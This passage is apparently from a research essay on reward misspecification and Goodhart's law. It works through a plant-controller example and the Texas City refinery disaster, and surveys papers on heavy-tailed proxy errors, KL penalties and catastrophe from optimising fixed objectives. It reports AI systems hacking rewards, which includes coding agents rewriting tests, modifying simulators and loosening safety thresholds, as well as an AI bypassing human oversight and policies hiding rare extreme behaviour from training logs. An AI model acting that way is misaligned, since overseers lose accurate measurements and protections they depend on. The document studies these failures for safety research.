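Skalse and colleagues found that a cleaning robot's reward can safely leave out a room the robot should clean, in an example where cleaning one room takes nothing away from another. Omissions become harmful when the goals compete for the same resources, as the two halves of the plant do.

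Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two remedies work in their model. The robot can hold constant every attribute that the proxy leaves out, although they admit that this is hard when the list of such attributes is long and unknown. Or the person can regularly replace the proxy with one that includes whatever matters most at that moment. The guarantee for this second remedy holds only if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how fast the person reacts. It also assumes that utility varies smoothly, which excludes sudden failures such as a valve bursting between two checks.

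### Errors in what the payoff does mention

Designers can also misjudge the aims they remember to include. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, distinguished three kinds of error, which they explained with the example of traffic control:

- misweighting: the proxy contains the right aims but gives one of them the wrong importance, for instance by counting carbon emissions too little;
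- ontological error: the proxy uses a different quantity to represent the same concept, such as average speed in place of commuting time;
- scope error: the proxy covers only some places or times, such as speeds on highways but not on local streets.

Using alarms to represent danger at the plant is an ontological error, because an alarm is a different kind of thing from the danger it is meant to signal. The plant also has sensors in only some areas, so danger elsewhere may not set off an alarm, which is a scope error.

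Pan and colleagues built nine proxy rewards in simulations of traffic, a pandemic, insulin treatment and an Atari game. They trained increasingly capable agents on each proxy, mainly by making the agents' neural networks 100 to 10,000 times larger. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as capability rose. In four of those five, it fell abruptly at a certain size, when the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour.

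One of the abrupt changes involved a car joining a highway. The designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp and kept it there. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the highway no longer had to make room, but the passengers on the ramp could not finish their commute.

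A correlation test might have exposed the speed proxy, which correlated negatively with the true reward in this task. But Pan and colleagues also found reward hacking where the correlation was strongly positive, so a high correlation among the behaviours an agent has already shown is weak evidence about what a more capable agent will do. Tests on a small controller are also weak evidence if the behaviour changes abruptly at a larger size.

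In these experiments, a model could be misaligned without being dangerous. In the insulin simulation, larger networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because the true reward was the cost of treatment, and the extra insulin cost more than it saved. In the Atari game, where agents were rewarded for surviving while shooting as little as possible, larger networks mostly scored better, although some agents exploited a bug that froze their plane at the start of the level. In 2022, Pan and colleagues expected reward hacking to become more pronounced as models grew, unless developers took countermeasures.

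### When a means becomes the end

Designers often reward progress towards a goal as well as the goal itself, because a learner rewarded only at the end learns slowly. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that even a small reward for progress can ruin the result.

Their example has three states. An agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. Each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$ and takes the agent to an intermediate state, where the reward is −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the goal, which gives a large reward $M$ and sends it back to the common state. The best policy always moves on. The worst policy moves to the intermediate state and stays there, for a reward of −1 per round.

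Suppose $M$ is 100 and $\epsilon$ is 0.01. The best policy reaches the goal about once in 102 rounds and earns 0.97 per round on average. Suppose a designer also gives the agent a proxy reward of 5 in the intermediate state, to mark it as progress. An agent that stays there collects a proxy reward of 5 per round, while one that keeps going to the goal collects about 1.03. The agent that maximises the proxy therefore stays and earns the lowest possible true reward.

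Marklund and colleagues describe this error as a mixture of reward and value, where the value of a state reflects the rewards an agent can expect from there onwards. With the numbers above, a proxy that is just over 2% value and the rest reward traps the agent. They prove that any fixed share of value has this effect if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough. The theorem covers only the three-state example, but they expect similar trouble wherever the agent can rarely reach highly rewarding states and can easily stay in unrewarding ones that lead to them.

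This kind of proxy can arise even if nobody writes it by hand. People choose a step partly for what it leads to, so a system that infers rewards from their choices can mistake a step's value for its reward. Marklund and colleagues point to an agent that learned the game *Montezuma's Revenge* from such an inferred reward. It had to climb a ladder and fetch a key to finish the level, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. A construction from 1999 can add rewards for progress without changing which policies are best, but the designer has to use it deliberately.

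A round without alarms at the plant is also a means to survival, but the alarm payoff rewards it for its own sake. Suppose the plant needs a yearly inspection that finds cracks but sets off alarms for a day. The inspection makes survival more likely but loses the controller a day of payoff. A controller that learns from alarms will therefore postpone it as long as possible. The alarm payoff is a more extreme case than Marklund and colleagues' proxy because it includes no reward for survival.

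### The Texas City refinery

Managers of a real plant once made a similar mistake. On March 23, 2005, explosions and fires at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), operators had pumped flammable liquid into a tower for over three hours without letting any out. At one point the liquid stood at 158 feet while the control system showed 7.9 feet, and a separate high-level alarm never sounded.

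The inquiry also found that BP relied heavily on the rate of personal injuries to judge the refinery's safety. That rate depends on things like protection against falls, whereas process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and chemical releases, depends on things like the condition of pipes and instruments. In July 2004 the refinery's managers reported their "best ever" injury rate to a visiting executive. Yet incidents in which substances escaped from equipment had risen from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. BP tracked the number of these incidents but did not use it to manage the refinery.

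A BP vice president told the inquiry that senior executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but held off because injury rates had improved. Six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever". An independent panel led by the former US secretary of state James Baker found that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety, the trade journalist Izundu reported. The panel also warned that a long period without a process accident doesn't show that all is well (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007).

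Pan and colleagues would call this an ontological error, because BP used one quantity to represent a concept that required another. Incentives made the problem worse, since BP assessed the site largely on financial and injury figures, and bonuses rose even after three deaths in 2004. In 2003 BP had dropped the completion of process safety tasks from its bonus formula. The refinery completed 95% of these tasks on time in 2002 and 79% in 2004.

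The Chemical Safety Board blamed the disaster on budget cuts, worn equipment, tired operators and poor training, as well as on reliance on the injury rate. Managers had other evidence of danger, including a business plan from that March which warned that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months", but the good injury figures helped to mask such warnings. The federal workplace safety agency could also miss such dangers because it concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates. Twenty years later, Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board marks 20th anniversary of Texas City refinery explosion* quoted the Board as listing new safety performance indicators among the industry's advances.

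### Cases in recent AI systems

At Texas City, people chose a poor measure and then trusted it. Current AI systems can also find weaknesses that a measure's designers did not know about. The 2022 paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* says that adversarial effects were not expected in its experiments, because its models were not capable enough to manipulate the reward. It warns that its findings might not hold for models that were.

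*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, now treats such manipulation as an established pattern and describes four levels at which a model can exploit its reward. A model may pad its answers or flatter, because evaluators tend to score such answers highly. It may reach a correct answer by a shortcut and invent the reasoning. It may exploit the blind spots of the model that judges it. It may also alter the evaluation environment, for example by rewriting the tests its code must pass.

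Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, collected 26 cases of surprising behaviour from across machine learning, most of them recounted for the first time by the scientists involved. They mostly left out staged tests of misconduct, so the behaviour usually appeared while researchers were working on something else. A collection like this shows that reward hacking occurs in many fields, but not how often it occurs.

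Dharna and colleagues describe a video game agent that sought out in-game drug-induced hallucinations, which let it appear to have succeeded at its task. This case is plainly benign because nothing outside the game was at stake. They also mention language models that manipulated a labelling system to make their own performance look better. The direct damage there is a false measurement, which matters only as much as the decisions people base on it.

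In a third case, more worrying for a plant, an AI system bypassed human oversight in a task that involved handling physical objects. This is a curiosity in research, but the same behaviour in a valve controller would remove a protection that operators depend on. The harm from a hack can also depend on whether anyone notices it. If a coding model rewrites its tests, a developer who notices loses an afternoon, but if nobody does and the code goes into the plant's control system, the error may stay hidden until it causes an explosion.

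## When a small error becomes a large loss

The alarm payoff underrates the plant's cautious setting by less than 0.01, but this is enough to make the controller choose the dangerous setting. Other proxies contain larger errors and do little damage. The average size of a proxy's errors is therefore a poor predictor of the harm they will do. The harm depends more on how extreme the errors can get and how often a policy that optimises the proxy encounters them.

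### How extreme the errors get

As with lucky measurements, let the measure be the goal plus an error:

$$M = G + \xi .$$

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study what happens to the goal $G$ as someone selects more strictly for a high measure $M$. For most of their results, they assume that the error $\xi$ is independent of the goal, so its distribution is the same for good and bad options.

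The answer depends on the error's tail, which is how fast the probability of a large error falls as the error grows. An error is heavy-tailed if its tail falls more slowly than any exponential curve:

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,\Pr(\xi > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t>0 .$$

An error that is not heavy-tailed is light-tailed. The bell curve has a light tail. Fewer than 1% of the values at least 4 standard deviations above its mean are also at least 5 above it. A power law, whose density falls as $x^{-\beta}$, has a heavy tail. With $\beta = 3.5$, 57% of errors larger than 4 are also larger than 5.

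*When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a blog post on the same model, explains why this matters. If the goal value and the error follow bell curves, an option with an extreme score usually has a fairly good goal value and a fairly large error, because an extreme value of either is so rare. If they have heavy tails, almost all of the score usually comes from one of the two.

Suppose the goal is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and two measures of it have errors with the same standard deviation, about 0.075. One error follows a bell curve and the other follows a power law ($\beta = 3.5$). Both measures have a correlation of 0.97 with the goal, so they would look equally good in a test on ordinary options.

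| Options selected | Average goal, bell-curve error | Average goal, power-law error |
|---|---|---|
| all | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| top 1 in 16 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| top 1 in 1,200 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| top 1 in 75,000 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| top 1 in 640,000 | 0.98 | 0.52 |

Under the power law, strict selection ends up no better than picking at random. Once the threshold is far above 1, an option needs a huge error to exceed it. A poor option needs an error only slightly larger than a good one does, so quality hardly affects which options are selected. For a while, the worse options among those selected even tend to have the higher scores, because a power-law error that exceeds some large value tends to exceed it by a wide margin, and the margin grows with the value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this negative correlation the strong Goodhart's law, because pushing the measure further then harms the goal, whereas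 under the weak form the correlation only falls to zero.

An exponential error is a borderline case. With an average error of 0.05, the average goal in this example rises to 0.95 and stays there however strict the selection becomes. If the goal and error both follow bell curves, the correlation among the top options approaches zero, but extremely slowly. If the error is a tenth as spread out as the goal, the measure remains useful until someone selects fewer than about 1 option in $10^{21}$.

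The effect of the error also depends on the goal's tail. When both follow power laws, the measure tracks the goal almost perfectly among the highest-scoring options if the error's tail is thinner than the goal's. If the error's tail is thicker, the correlation between measure and goal becomes negative among those options, though in one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples this happens only when selecting about 1 option in 4 million.

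They also offer a rough rule for errors with thick tails. If the correlation between measure and goal is 0.9, selecting much less than the top half can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule can be too cautious. For the power-law measure in the table, it sets the limit at about the top 26%, but the average goal keeps improving until about the top 6%.

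### When the error depends on the goal

Independence is a strong assumption. A reviewer, in comments published with *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, argues that people usually worry about Goodhart's law because a proxy behaves differently in different circumstances. Such errors are unlike random noise. For example, smiles on human-looking faces are ordinarily a sign of happy people, but they would not be in a world with far more imitation faces than human ones.

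If the error is not independent of the goal, selecting the highest scores can be much worse than selecting at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has zero mean and the same variance at every value of the goal, but a thicker tail where the goal is worse. Nearly all the extreme scores come from terrible options, and as selection gets stricter, the average goal value falls without limit.

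Their more concrete example is a simulated recommendation system whose user gradually comes to prefer whatever the system has already shown. The measure underestimates this effect but still has a 0.8 correlation with the user's true satisfaction. Out of 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the one that scored highest on the measure scored 986 for true satisfaction, while the highest true satisfaction score was 56,539.

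In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the independence assumption and still find a benign outcome for bell-curve errors and a harmful one in a heavy-tailed example. But a counterexample in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that light tails do not guarantee a good outcome. In it, the goal follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Options within 1 of the average get a bell-curve error with a standard deviation of 2, and all other options get no error. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every value of the goal. Yet a score above 6 is about a million times as likely to come from a mediocre option with a lucky error as from an option that is really that good. Strict selection would work if every option had the same error as the mediocre ones, but it fails here because the best options are measured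 more accurately.

### Staying close to the starting model

Developers of language models try to limit the damage from reward errors by keeping the trained model close to its starting point. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they fit a reward model to people's judgements and then train a base model $\pi_0$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[U(\pi)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

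where $U$ is the learned reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The second term is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)} .$$

The divergence is zero if the new policy and the base model are identical, and large if the new policy often does things that the base model almost never does. Suppose the base model takes some action once in a million rounds and the new policy takes it once in a thousand. If the two otherwise behave alike, the divergence is about 0.006 nats per round (nats are the unit used with natural logarithms).

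Kwa and colleagues prove that this KL penalty can fail completely. They write the proxy reward as true value plus error. If the error makes the base model's rewards heavy-tailed, then for any target reward and any limit on the KL divergence, however small, some policy exceeds the target while staying within the limit. If the true value is light-tailed and the limit is small, that policy's average true value is almost the same as the base model's.

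To construct such a policy, choose a high threshold $t$ and raise the probability of rewards above $t$ to $c/t$. Each of those rewards is worth more than $t$, so the change adds at least about $c$ to the average. Its cost in KL divergence is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{\Pr(U>t)} .$$

For a gain of $c = 10$, if the tail of the reward falls as $t^{-2.5}$, the KL divergence required is about 0.1 nats at a threshold of 1,000 and 0.0002 at a threshold of a million, so the same gain requires less divergence as the rewards get more extreme. If the tail falls as $e^{-t}$, the required divergence is about 10 nats at either threshold.

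At a threshold of a million, the policy does something extreme once in 100,000 rounds and otherwise behaves like the base model. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a blog post that presents the same theorem, warns that an observer could find it hard to tell the two apart. A commenter objected that rewards large enough to shape a policy would stand out during training. The reply was that this is true of current methods, but that in future training the extreme cases might never appear in the logs, for instance if the agent works through them internally.

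"Catastrophic" in these titles describes optimisation that leaves true value where it started, which is milder than irreparable harm. One reader objected that ending up where you began isn't very bad. An author replied that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", the loss of an old skill when a neural network learns a new one, and added that for a very capable system the starting point might be dangerous.

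The theorem shows only that such policies exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence both grow during training, which could allow true value to grow too. They also prove that if error and true value are independent and light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, the best policy's true value grows without limit as the developers relax the penalty. A bounded reward also rules out the heavy-tailed failure, because no reward can then be extreme enough to make up for its rarity.

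### Tests on real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on the 1.4-billion-parameter language model Pythia and a larger one called Starling 7B-alpha. They examined both models' scores for 30,000 strings of random text, and Starling's scores for 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. Most of the scores roughly followed a bell curve, although Starling's scores for random text were ambiguous. They also searched for strings that Starling would overrate. If a policy produced the best of these strings 1% of the time and otherwise copied the Llama model, its average reward would rise by less than 0.03 and its KL divergence by over 13 nats. So neither model showed the kind of tail that the theorem requires.

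This is reassuring about these two models, but less so about others. The tests measured rewards, not errors, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings. Experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* had already found that true performance declines under heavy optimisation. Independent errors would not produce that decline if reward models have light tails. Kwa and colleagues suspect the errors depend on the true value. They also expect heavier tails in rewards that come from the outside world, such as trading profits.

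A single test for a whole reward model may also hide differences between prompts. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimated the tail of the reward separately for 500 prompts, using 1,024 answers to each, and found tails ranging from light to heavy. The rewards have a fixed maximum, and "heavy" here means that many answers score close to it, so the finding does not contradict the earlier tests. But it suggests that the same amount of optimisation can be safe for one prompt and harmful for another.

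### An error in one situation in a thousand

A controller that earns a reward of 0 or 1 per round can't receive an extreme reward, but it can still lose everything if it keeps returning to a situation where that reward is wrong.

Suppose the plant's designers train a model on simulated rounds to estimate the survival chance. In 0.1% of the rounds a relief line is shut, which is always fatal, but the model estimates a survival chance of 1. In all other rounds the model correctly estimates a survival chance of 0.999. Its average error is 0.001, and a random test of 1,000 rounds has a 37% chance of including none with the line shut. A controller that maximises the estimate shuts the line in every round, so the real plant fails in the first round and the model's average error rises from 0.001 to 1.

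Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse this problem for language models that choose among their own answers. They measure a reward model's quality by its mean squared error $\varepsilon^2$ on answers from the base model $\pi_0$. How much that tells us about another policy $\pi$ depends on coverage, which they define as

$$C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

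The coverage number $C^{\pi}$ is 1 if $\pi$ and the base model are the same, and large if $\pi$ favours answers that the base model rarely gives. The average error under $\pi$ is at most $\sqrt{C^{\pi}\varepsilon^2}$. In the relief-line example, the controller's coverage number is 1,000 and the mean squared error $\varepsilon^2$ is 0.001, so the limit is 1, which equals the controller's actual error.

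A cleverer method of choosing doesn't remove the problem. Huang and colleagues prove that every method has cases where it falls short of a good reference policy by at least $\frac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, where $C$ is the coverage number of the reference policy. With the plant's numbers, the shortfall is at least 0.25. A learner can't tell from the estimates alone whether a rare option with a high score is excellent or overrated. It will sometimes choose an overrated option if it takes such options, and sometimes miss the best one if it avoids them.

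The amount of search determines how soon the error takes effect. In best-of-N sampling, a system draws $N$ candidates from the base model and picks the one with the highest estimated reward. If the candidates at the plant are rounds drawn from the simulated data, the system picks a fatal round whenever there is at least one among them.

| Candidates | Chance of choosing the fatal option |
|---|---|
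| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

More candidates also bring more good options, which is why best-of-N usually helps at first. Huang and colleagues derive an upper bound on its regret, with one term that shrinks roughly as $C/N$ and another that grows as $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$. On grade-school maths problems, they found accuracy rose with $N$ and later fell, while the estimated reward kept rising. They warn that in practice it may be impossible to know where accuracy will start to fall, especially for a single prompt.

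### When a low average error is enough

A low average error does protect a learner if its policy can't concentrate on the places where the error is. Suppose neither the optimised policy nor the best policy enters any situation, or takes any action there, more than $k$ times as often as the data do. If the average error in the data is $e$, each policy meets an average error of at most $ke$. The optimised policy looks at least as good as the best one on the estimates, so its true payoff falls short by at most

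$$2ke .$$

With $e = 0.001$ and $k = 10$, the shortfall is at most 0.02. If every combination of situation and action makes up at least 1% of the data, no policy can choose one more than 100 times as often as it appears there, so the same average error allows a shortfall of at most 0.2. Reducing the average error to 0.00005 lowers that limit to 0.01. For any fixed set of data that includes every combination, a low enough average error therefore keeps the shortfall small, but the rarer the rarest combination is, the lower the error must be. At the plant, where the fatal combination makes up 0.1% of the data, an average error of 0.001 gives no guarantee about the shortfall.

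Huang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for language models. When the base model covers good answers well, the best methods have a regret of about $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, which is small if $C$ and $\varepsilon^2$ are both small. Best-of-N comes close to this when $N$ is well chosen and no answer is much more likely under the good policy than under the base model.

### Survival chances and their logarithms

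A small shortfall per round can add up to a large one over a whole run. To keep the added risk below 1% over 1,000 rounds, a controller's average shortfall can be at most 0.00001 per round. With $k = 10$, the formula then requires the average error in the data to be at most 0.0000005. Standard tests are unlikely to show whether a reward model is that accurate.

A policy can also stay close to a safe one in each round and still be much more likely to fail over a whole run. Suppose the base model shuts the relief line once in a million rounds and the new policy does so once in a thousand. Per round, the divergence between them is 0.006 nats and their average payoffs differ by less than 0.001. Over 1,000 rounds, the base model's survival chance is 99.9% and the new policy's is 37%, the same as for settings A and B. A limit on the divergence over the whole run would rule out the new policy, because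 the total is about 6 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, a total of 0.0002 nats would keep the two survival chances within 1 percentage point of each other.

A survival chance lies between 0 and 1, so an estimate of it can't be wrong by more than 1. Its logarithm has no lower limit, so the error in the logarithm can be arbitrarily large. If the true chance is one in a million and the estimate is 0.99, the estimate is off by about 0.99, but its natural logarithm is off by 13.8. If the true chance is 0, the error in the logarithm is infinite. This is an inference from the definitions, as the papers on heavy tails don't discuss survival chances.

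Logarithms don't always make the errors heavy-tailed. If true survival chances were spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the model always estimated 0.99, the tail of the logarithmic error would fall exponentially, which counts as light. The error can be infinite only if some actions mean certain death. The theorem about unlimited proxy reward also doesn't carry over directly, because the logarithm of an estimated chance is never above 0. The danger is that true value can fall without limit while the estimate looks fine. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* notes that its theorem guarantees nothing when true value is heavy-tailed, and that true value could even go to minus infinity. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst case, the largest errors also belong to the worst outcomes.

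Designers could keep the logarithms bounded by cutting them off at some minimum, say −5, but certain death would then count the same as a 0.7% chance of survival. Kwa and colleagues describe the same drawback for a trading agent. If its designers limited the range of its reward, the agent would have no incentive to avoid huge losses.

### Errors that do no harm

These results might suggest that a designer should remove every error, starting with the largest. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, argue that this is the wrong way to judge a proxy, because an error's effect also depends on how the learner is trained. They study policy gradient, the usual method of training language models by reinforcement learning. It adjusts a score for each possible output, and a higher score makes the output more likely. In the simplest version of their model, the score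 of output $y$ changes at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y) - V\bigr),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is its current probability, $r(y)$ its proxy reward and $V$ the policy's average proxy reward.

Some reward errors hardly matter. An output with a reward below the policy's initial average will generally lose probability, so it makes little difference whether its reward is slightly too low or far too low. The exception is the output with the highest true reward, which the learner ought to find. An output that the initial policy almost never produces also has little influence, because everything it contributes is multiplied by its tiny probability.

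Other errors in the reward help the policy reach the best output. Suppose the best output is rare at first and a mediocre one is common. The mediocre output beats the average, and its score rises much faster because it is common. The policy settles on it and can stay there for an arbitrarily long time. Shang and colleagues illustrated this with rewards of 1 for the best output, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for the rest. The policy stalled at the mediocre output under these correct rewards, but went straight to the best one when they wrongly gave the mediocre output −1 as well.

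The effect also appeared in a language model. Shang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half the reward for following just one could lead the model to learn only the easier one. Rewarding the model only when it followed both could teach it both. When the instructions were about equally hard at first, both reward schemes tended to work.

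The idea has been less useful so far for choosing reward models. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each and checked whether a reward model's accuracy predicted how much the language model improved. Leaving out errors that were probably harmless usually improved the prediction, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

The paper's result about rare outputs is consistent with the relief-line example, where an error in 0.1% of the data was fatal, because the two involve different kinds of search. Best-of-N with thousands of candidates selects the one with the highest estimate, however rare it is, whereas policy gradient starts from what the policy already does. With policy gradient, rarity only delays the error's effect, so the paper's guarantee holds for a limited training time. In a version of the model with just two outputs, an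 overrated output that starts at 0.1% takes about nine times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 1%.

"Beneficial" here also means that true reward rises faster during training. A language model can produce thousands of bad answers during training with little harm, but a plant controller's first bad choice may destroy the plant. The alarm payoff is also too low for setting A, which has the highest true payoff. This error is harmful because it teaches the controller to avoid the best setting.

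## Catastrophe from competent pursuit of a fixed objective

A designer who finds an error in a proxy, such as the missing sensors at the plant, can usually correct it. In March 2026, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argued that such corrections are not enough once an agent is capable enough. Their paper on consequentialist objectives and catastrophe gives conditions under which almost any fixed objective that scores outcomes leads to catastrophe. Simple or random behaviour is safe under the same conditions, so the danger comes from the agent's competence.

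In one example, a coding agent tries to reduce the number of power outages. Some outages come from protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It also modifies the simulator so that its code keeps passing the tests. Both changes improve its score and make a catastrophic blackout more likely. The March paper argues that there are too many possible tricks of this kind to rule them all out in advance.

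### Scoring outcomes and scoring actions

A consequentialist objective scores each outcome, regardless of how the agent brought it about. The alarm payoff is an example, since the controller earns the same for a quiet round whether it lowered the pressure or disconnected the siren. An objective that scores actions would instead reward the controller for choosing setting A, or for matching the engineer's choice, whatever happened afterwards.

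The difference matters most when the scores are poor. Suppose a more capable controller can choose among a million sequences of commands and can accurately predict the result of each. Of these sequences, 990,000 leave the plant running normally, in one of 10 possible conditions. The other 10,000 each wreck it in a different way. So 10 of the 10,010 possible outcomes are safe.

If the designer scores the sequences at random, the controller in effect picks a random sequence, and the plant survives 99% of the time. If the designer scores the outcomes at random, the controller picks a random outcome and finds a sequence that produces it, so the plant survives only 0.1% of the time.

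Scoring actions rather than outcomes doesn't guarantee safety. A controller that adds up its action scores over many rounds may steer towards situations where high-scoring actions are available, so its choices again depend on outcomes.

### Two reference points

These two survival rates correspond to the two reference points in the March paper. In its model, a true reward $r^*$ scores every outcome, and the designer gives the agent a proxy reward $\hat r$. The agent knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. A policy or reward is uninformed if the designer chose it without any information about $r^*$.

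- The contemporary value $V_0$ is the expected true reward of the best uninformed policy. In the example it is 0.99, if a safe outcome is worth 1 and a wreck 0.
- The primordial value $\bar V$ is the expected true reward when a capable agent optimises an uninformed reward. In the example it is about 0.001.

The names make sense if people have spent a long time improving the world for themselves. An agent that acts without any aim leaves most of those improvements in place, but a capable agent with an arbitrary goal rearranges the world to suit that goal. The result may be no better for people than the world was before they improved it.

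The paper assumes, without proving it, that most disasters take skill to bring about, so random behaviour is safe in its model. In its simplest worked case, as in the example of the million sequences, a random policy is more likely to be safe than a random outcome.

### How many bits a safe reward must carry

The main theorem concerns a safety threshold $V^\dagger$ between the two reference points. It gives the least information that a proxy must carry about the true reward if the agent's expected true reward is to reach the threshold. Besides an agent that knows its environment and fully optimises the proxy, the theorem assumes that

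- the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, so the reward of one outcome reveals nothing about another;
- the true reward is unrelated to which outcomes the agent can attain;
- the designer fixes the proxy without knowing which outcomes will be attainable.

Under these conditions,

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\left[V^\dagger \log_2\frac{V^\dagger}{\varepsilon} + (1-V^\dagger)\log_2\frac{1-V^\dagger}{1-\varepsilon}\right].$$

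The left side is the mutual information, the number of bits that the proxy carries about the true reward. If the designer conveys the preferences in a message of fixed length, the message must be at least that long. On the right, $\varepsilon$ is the primordial value plus half a standard deviation, which allows for negative rewards. If no reward is negative, $\varepsilon$ can be the primordial value itself. The number $p$ is the chance, averaged over the environments the agent might face, that a capable agent could produce the most attainable outcome if it tried.

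The bracketed term is roughly the number of bits needed to point to a safe outcome. With $V^\dagger = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, it is about 4 bits. Certain safety would take about 10 bits, the number needed to pick out one item in a thousand.

The factor $1/p$ arises because a safe outcome is useless if the agent can't reach it. Suppose the outcomes fall into a million groups and only one group will be attainable. The designer doesn't know which, so the proxy has to favour a safe outcome in every group. Since the rewards are independent, information about one group doesn't help with the others, and the designer needs a million times as many bits as for a single group.

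With the numbers above, that comes to 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is manageable. The March paper's figures for its coding agent are much larger because each outcome is the entire future record of prompts, data and logs. Specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and the proxy might need to cover millions or billions of them.

But a terabyte is the space needed to record one complete future. The theorem counts only the bits needed to separate safe futures from the rest. If one future in a thousand is safe, that takes 10 bits, however long the record is. A terabyte would be needed only if safe futures were astronomically rare. This could be true if the comparison includes every possible record, since most of those are gibberish.

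The assumption of independent rewards is also doubtful. At the plant, a single rule such as "the tank is intact" determines whether many different outcomes are safe. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy prove a second version of the theorem for outcomes that fall into known groups with the same reward. The formula is the same, except that $p$ now refers to groups. They argue that $p$ stays small because similar outcomes tend to be about equally attainable. That seems reasonable for narrow groups, but a broad group such as "the plant has shut down safely" may almost always be attainable. In that case $p$ is close to 1 and the factor of a million disappears. Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller treatment of generalisation to later work.

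Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) reach a related result in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* without assuming that rewards are independent. In a finite world where no state is perfect, a proxy that misjudges a single state is enough for unlimited optimisation to lead to the worst possible state.

Cross and colleagues give the example of a railway junction where two trains approach two switches. People value the four possible configurations at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. A proxy that is right about the first three but gives the crash a value of 1 will lead an optimiser to choose the crash. With 10 switches there are 1,024 configurations, and the proxy can be right about 1,023 of them and still be catastrophic. If people consider some states perfect, a catastrophic proxy has to misjudge all of them as well as the worst state, so designers can tolerate more error.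 Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy can pass a test of accuracy, but not that training is likely to produce one.

### Why limited capability does best

Reducing the agent's power to optimise can make a flawed proxy useful. The March paper models this with a KL penalty like the one developers use for language models. The agent starts from a uniform choice among the best uninformed policies, and a number $\lambda$ sets how strongly the proxy pulls it away. The probability of a policy is then proportional to

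$$e^{\lambda \times \text{expected proxy reward}} .$$

Suppose half of the 990,000 safe command sequences give ordinary output, with a true reward of 0.6, and half give high output, with a true reward of 1. Every wreck has a true reward of 0. The proxy is extra output as measured by a flow meter. The meter reads 1 for high output and 0 for ordinary output and almost all wrecks. Only one sequence bursts a pipe, which makes the meter read 2.

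| Optimisation pressure $\lambda$ | Chance of the burst pipe | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.03% | 0.997 |
| 10 | 4% | 0.96 |
| 15 | 87% | 0.13 |
| 20 | 99.9% | 0.001 |

Moderate pressure favours high output, because so many sequences produce it. Strong pressure favours the burst pipe, because its score is highest.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy call the general result Goldilocks' law. Some proxy, applied with some positive amount of pressure, beats the best uninformed policy, however few bits the designer can convey. The law requires only that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value. In the proof, the proxy is a faint copy of the true reward plus independent noise. The noise cancels out, so slight pressure shifts probability towards policies that are better on average. A designer can't use the law to find the best level of pressure,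 and in the table a controller is near its best at $\lambda = 10$ but near ruin at $\lambda = 15$.

### Degrees of catastrophe

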